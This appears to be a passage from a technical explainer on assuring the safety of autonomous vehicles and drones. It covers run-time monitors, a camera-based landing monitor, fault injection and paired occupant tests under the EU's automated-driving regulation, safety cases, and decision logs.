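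*Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, a set of slides by Skoog, links a midair collision to loss of life and a collision with the ground to loss of property. This ranking is reasonable for an uncrewed aircraft over a desert, but over a town the aircraft could hit people on the ground. The later design in the slides includes a separate monitor for avoiding people.

Giving control to the monitor with the worst consequence can go wrong if monitors report only severity, without probability. Suppose one monitor detects a one-in-a-million chance of a death and another detects a 50% chance of a serious injury, where a serious injury counts as 0.1 of a death. The first gets control if monitors report only severity, but the second does if they report expected harm, because 0.05 is far greater than 0.000001. A regulator who supplied the weights would also have to specify whether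 monitors should report severity or expected harm.

The other danger is that preventing the worst outcome may cause another harm, for example by diving away from an aircraft towards a school. Skoog's diagram of the later design allows for this by including manoeuvres that the monitors have ruled out, sorted by consequence.

NASA began flight tests of the first version in May 2017. One test created a conflict between following the route, staying out of a no-fly zone and avoiding a tall obstacle. Because of the pandemic, the next round took place in linked simulators. *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021) reports that the system resolved conflicts between simultaneous hazards in those simulations. Simulation can check the switching logic well, but it is weaker evidence that each monitor would detect its hazard in real weather.

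Another NASA group, working on small drones over cities, designed an onboard system that runs independently of the autopilot and assesses several kinds of hazard in real time (Ancel, Young and colleagues, 2022). Ancel (2024) describes flight tests in which such a system could start an emergency response itself or leave it to the pilot. The company Shield AI (2025), which makes autonomous flight software, has also tested a multi-monitor system in flight.

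### Certifying a landing by camera

Run-time assurance is harder when the monitor has to interpret a picture. Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2021), in *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV*, studied a 7 kg drone carrying medical equipment, such as a defibrillator, across a city. They first ranked what could happen on the ground:

| Outcome | Severity (1–5) |
|---|---|
| The drone causes an accident involving moving vehicles | 5 |
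| The drone injures people on the ground | 4 |
| Fire threatens wildlife or the environment | 3 |
| The drone hits a building, bridge or power line | 3 |
| The drone hits a parked vehicle | 2 |

Traffic comes first because a drone that lands on a busy road can cause a crash that kills several people. A parachute lowers the severity of hitting a pedestrian from 4 to 2, the same as damage to the drone, but it doesn't stop a driver from swerving. Guerin and colleagues therefore want landing software to avoid roads "at all costs". The low-fuel agent, which chose an empty public road, would fail this requirement even though it followed its own ranking.

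They also propose three levels of evidence. At the lowest level, the operator only declares that the system meets the requirements. At the middle level, the operator tests it on public data and on video from the actual area of operation, and adds a monitor to any function that relies on machine learning. At the highest level, an independent party confirms the results, and the tests cover a wide range of light and weather.

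Like the vision-based planner described earlier, their own prototype labels camera images with a neural network, and the drone looks for a landing zone far from roads and cars. A monitor then checks the proposed zone by running a version of the network ten times, with a different random half of certain connections switched off each time. If the answers vary a lot, the network is probably unsure. The monitor accepts a pixel only if

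average road score + 3 × standard deviation ≤ 0.125

and applies the same test to each of the three road and car categories. The limit of 0.125 is what a random guess among the network's eight categories would give. A pixel with an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.02 passes with 0.11. If the standard deviation rises to 0.03, the total is 0.14 and the monitor rejects the pixel.

Guerin and colleagues show results for two images. The network did reasonably well on one from the same collection as its training data, but clearly failed on the other, which a drone had filmed at sunset from a different height. The monitor flagged much of the road area that the network had missed in the sunset image and correctly left one safe patch unflagged, but it did not flag many areas containing roads.

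Two images are too few to show how often the monitor works. The monitor also isn't independent of the function it checks, because both rely on the same trained network. If the network consistently mistakes a wet road for a canal, all ten runs may agree and the monitor will accept the mistake. A map of known roads would catch that error, and Guerin and colleagues suggest combining such a map with the monitor in future work.

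The monitor is also slow. It took up to 5 seconds to check a small part of the image and over a minute to check the whole image, using a powerful graphics card that a drone might not be able to carry. If the monitor rejected two zones and accepted a third, the drone could spend 15 seconds deciding where to land.

### Breaking parts on purpose

European approval already requires fault injection, which means deliberately causing a failure to see how the vehicle responds. Under the text quoted in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), testers must check how the driving system reacts to "a fault in any individual unit" by feeding in the signals that a broken part would produce. For example, they could make a working brake controller signal falling pressure and see where the car stops.

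A car with 50 units has 50 possible single faults, which is a manageable number, but 1,225 possible pairs. Simulation can cover many more of these than a test track can, without endangering anyone. The regulation allows simulation for situations that are difficult to create physically, provided the manufacturer shows that the simulated results match physical tests, but simulation can't replace the required physical tests.

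Testers should also feed the software false information, because many dangerous failures don't involve a broken part. They could report full seats when the car is empty, a side impact when the collision was frontal, or a clear crossing when a dummy is standing on it. The aim is to find how large an error has to be before the vehicle endangers the wrong person.

### Changing only who is aboard

Unlike these tests, a paired test can measure how much weight the software gives to occupants. It repeats the same failure on the same road and changes only the number of people inside or outside the vehicle.

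The taxi with weakening brakes shows how this works. Stopping in the lane has an expected harm of 0.002 for each passenger and 0.002 for the driver behind. The tester gradually raises the risk to the pedestrian at the crossing until the taxi stops in its lane instead of rolling on. If n passengers are aboard and each has w times the weight of a person outside, the taxi switches when the pedestrian's risk reaches

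r = 0.002 + 0.002 × w × n

Different rules therefore give different patterns:

| Rule | Empty | One passenger | Two passengers | Four passengers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystanders first | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Everyone counts equally | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| Occupants count double | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.018 |
| Occupants first | 0.002 | Never | Never | Never |

A single pair of tests isn't enough. Under equal weights, a taxi stops for a pedestrian risk of 0.005 when empty but keeps going with two people aboard. A regulator who failed every car whose choice depended on its passengers would therefore reject equal weighting, which the EU permits. The regulator has to find the pedestrian risk at which the car's choice changes for each number of passengers. A simulator could search between 0 and 0.02, halving the range each time, and find that point to within 0.0005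 in about six runs per number of passengers.

The tester must change only the signal from the seat sensors. Four adults add about 300 kg, which lengthens the stopping distance, so an empty car should carry the same weight in ballast. The tester also needs the software's risk estimates to determine why a taxi switched too late. The software may undervalue pedestrians, or it may have underestimated the danger at the crossing.

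The same method can detect self-protection. A tester could change the recorded value of a van's cargo or the replacement cost of a drone and leave the danger to people unchanged. If the vehicle then chose an option more dangerous for people, its software would be putting property ahead of their safety. A tester could also run a drone's landing planner on the same field with no dummies, one dummy and ten.

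### What approval authorities ask for

The EU regulation requires pass and fail criteria to be based on the annex that contains the ranking clauses. A manufacturer must therefore comply with the ban on putting occupants' lives ahead of lives outside the vehicle, and an approval authority must be satisfied that it does. Neither has official guidance on how to show compliance.

*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), the first interpretation of the regulation from the European Commission's research centre, goes through the annex point by point. For critical traffic situations and emergency operation, failures, and minimal risk manoeuvres, it states only that the document includes no guidance. A first addendum, from early 2025, covers safety management and remote management. The second, also from 2025, covers testing and the operational design domain,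 but again gives no guidance on any point of that annex.

Under the second addendum, manufacturers run most of the tests, while the authority agrees on the test settings and chooses which tests to carry out or witness. The authority also spot-checks the safety argument. The regulation's examples of settings include the car's speed, the type and position of a target, and the curve of the lane, but not the number of people aboard. Authorities in two countries could therefore approve similar cars after asking very different questions about whom the cars protect.

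An authority could ask for the formula, the weights and the results of paired tests without waiting for better guidance, because the regulation already requires the manufacturer's safety analysis to cover the decision-making process behind emergency manoeuvres. The research centre plans to cover more of the regulation, so it could make such requests routine by adding a page about them to its next addendum.

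UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) is broader. It covers critical situations, failures, simulation, safety cases and confirmatory tests, and GlobalAutoRegs adds that it includes templates for reports from vehicles in service. A regulator could include a test of priorities under these topics, but the published summaries mention no such test. According to UNECE, text proposed for the guidance lets manufacturers choose or combine methods for showing that a vehicle matches a competent and careful driver, and presumes no method to be better. This flexibility helps when companies use different technology, but it also lets a company choose a method that compares total harm without separating harm to passengers from harm to pedestrians.

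The second phase of the UN work could add a test of priorities to the rules. GlobalAutoRegs lists interim drafts for release by January 2028.

### What a safety case could show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Manufacturers usually write one about overall risk, but they could also write one about a ranking. Its main claim might be that after any single failure, the car gives a life outside at least as much weight as a life inside. The argument would then need evidence for several smaller claims:

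- The written rule gives the intended answer in an agreed set of cases, including ties and cases in which every option breaks a limit.
- The decision software follows that rule, as shown by a proof or by paired tests.
- The software's estimates of who is present, and how likely they are to be hurt, stay accurate enough under injected faults.
- No other part of the software, such as a collision-avoidance system or a reward used in training, can override the rule.
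- The company repeats these checks whenever an update could change the result.

The fourth claim is easy to overlook. A shuttle's planner may weigh harm to everyone equally while a separate emergency brake responds only to threats to the shuttle. The shuttle's priorities would then depend on which part had control at that moment.

A safety case can also mislead, because the company that writes it chooses the claims and the tests. An outside assessor should therefore pick some of the paired tests without warning the company. Under the EU regulation, a manufacturer may keep its most confidential analysis on its own premises but must let the authority inspect it. The authority could then see the weights even if competitors could not.

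### Why casualty figures can't settle the question

Checking vehicles by counting who gets hurt on the road can take years. The EU regulation mentions 1 death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible safety target. Even with no deaths, a fleet would have to operate for about 30 million hours before there was 95% confidence that it met this target. A fleet of 1,500 cars, each driving 10 hours a day, would take about five and a half years to reach that total.

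Evidence about a ranking would take far longer to collect, because only a few of those hours involve a failure that forces a choice between risk to occupants and risk to bystanders. Suppose such a failure happens once per million hours, or between five and six times a year in that fleet, and every case resembles the shuttle's. If the software always chose the crossing, each emergency would have a 0.8% chance of killing the pedestrian. The fleet would need about 370 such emergencies, or nearly 70 years, before the chance of at least one death reached 95%, and the company would have replaced the software many times by then.

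Real emergencies also differ from each other. If more pedestrians than passengers die, the cause could be the ranking, poor sensors, or the lack of bodywork around pedestrians. Comparing companies wouldn't help much either, since one may operate on motorways and another in city centres.

Records of decisions are much more informative than records of injuries. After each emergency stop or forced landing, the vehicle could store the options it considered, the estimated risk to each person, the number of people it had detected, the software version and its choice. An inspector could recalculate the choice from the estimates. If the choice doesn't follow from them, the decision software is at fault. If it does follow but the estimates were badly wrong, the problem lies in perception or prediction.

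One such record can help pin down a hidden weight even when nobody is hurt. If the shuttle's software uses a weighted sum, and its log lists the four sets of risks and records that it chose the barrier, its pedestrian weight must lie between about 1.14 and 100. A second emergency with different risks would usually narrow that range. This works only if the vehicle also records the options it rejected, because the path it took doesn't reveal what other risks it accepted to protect someone.
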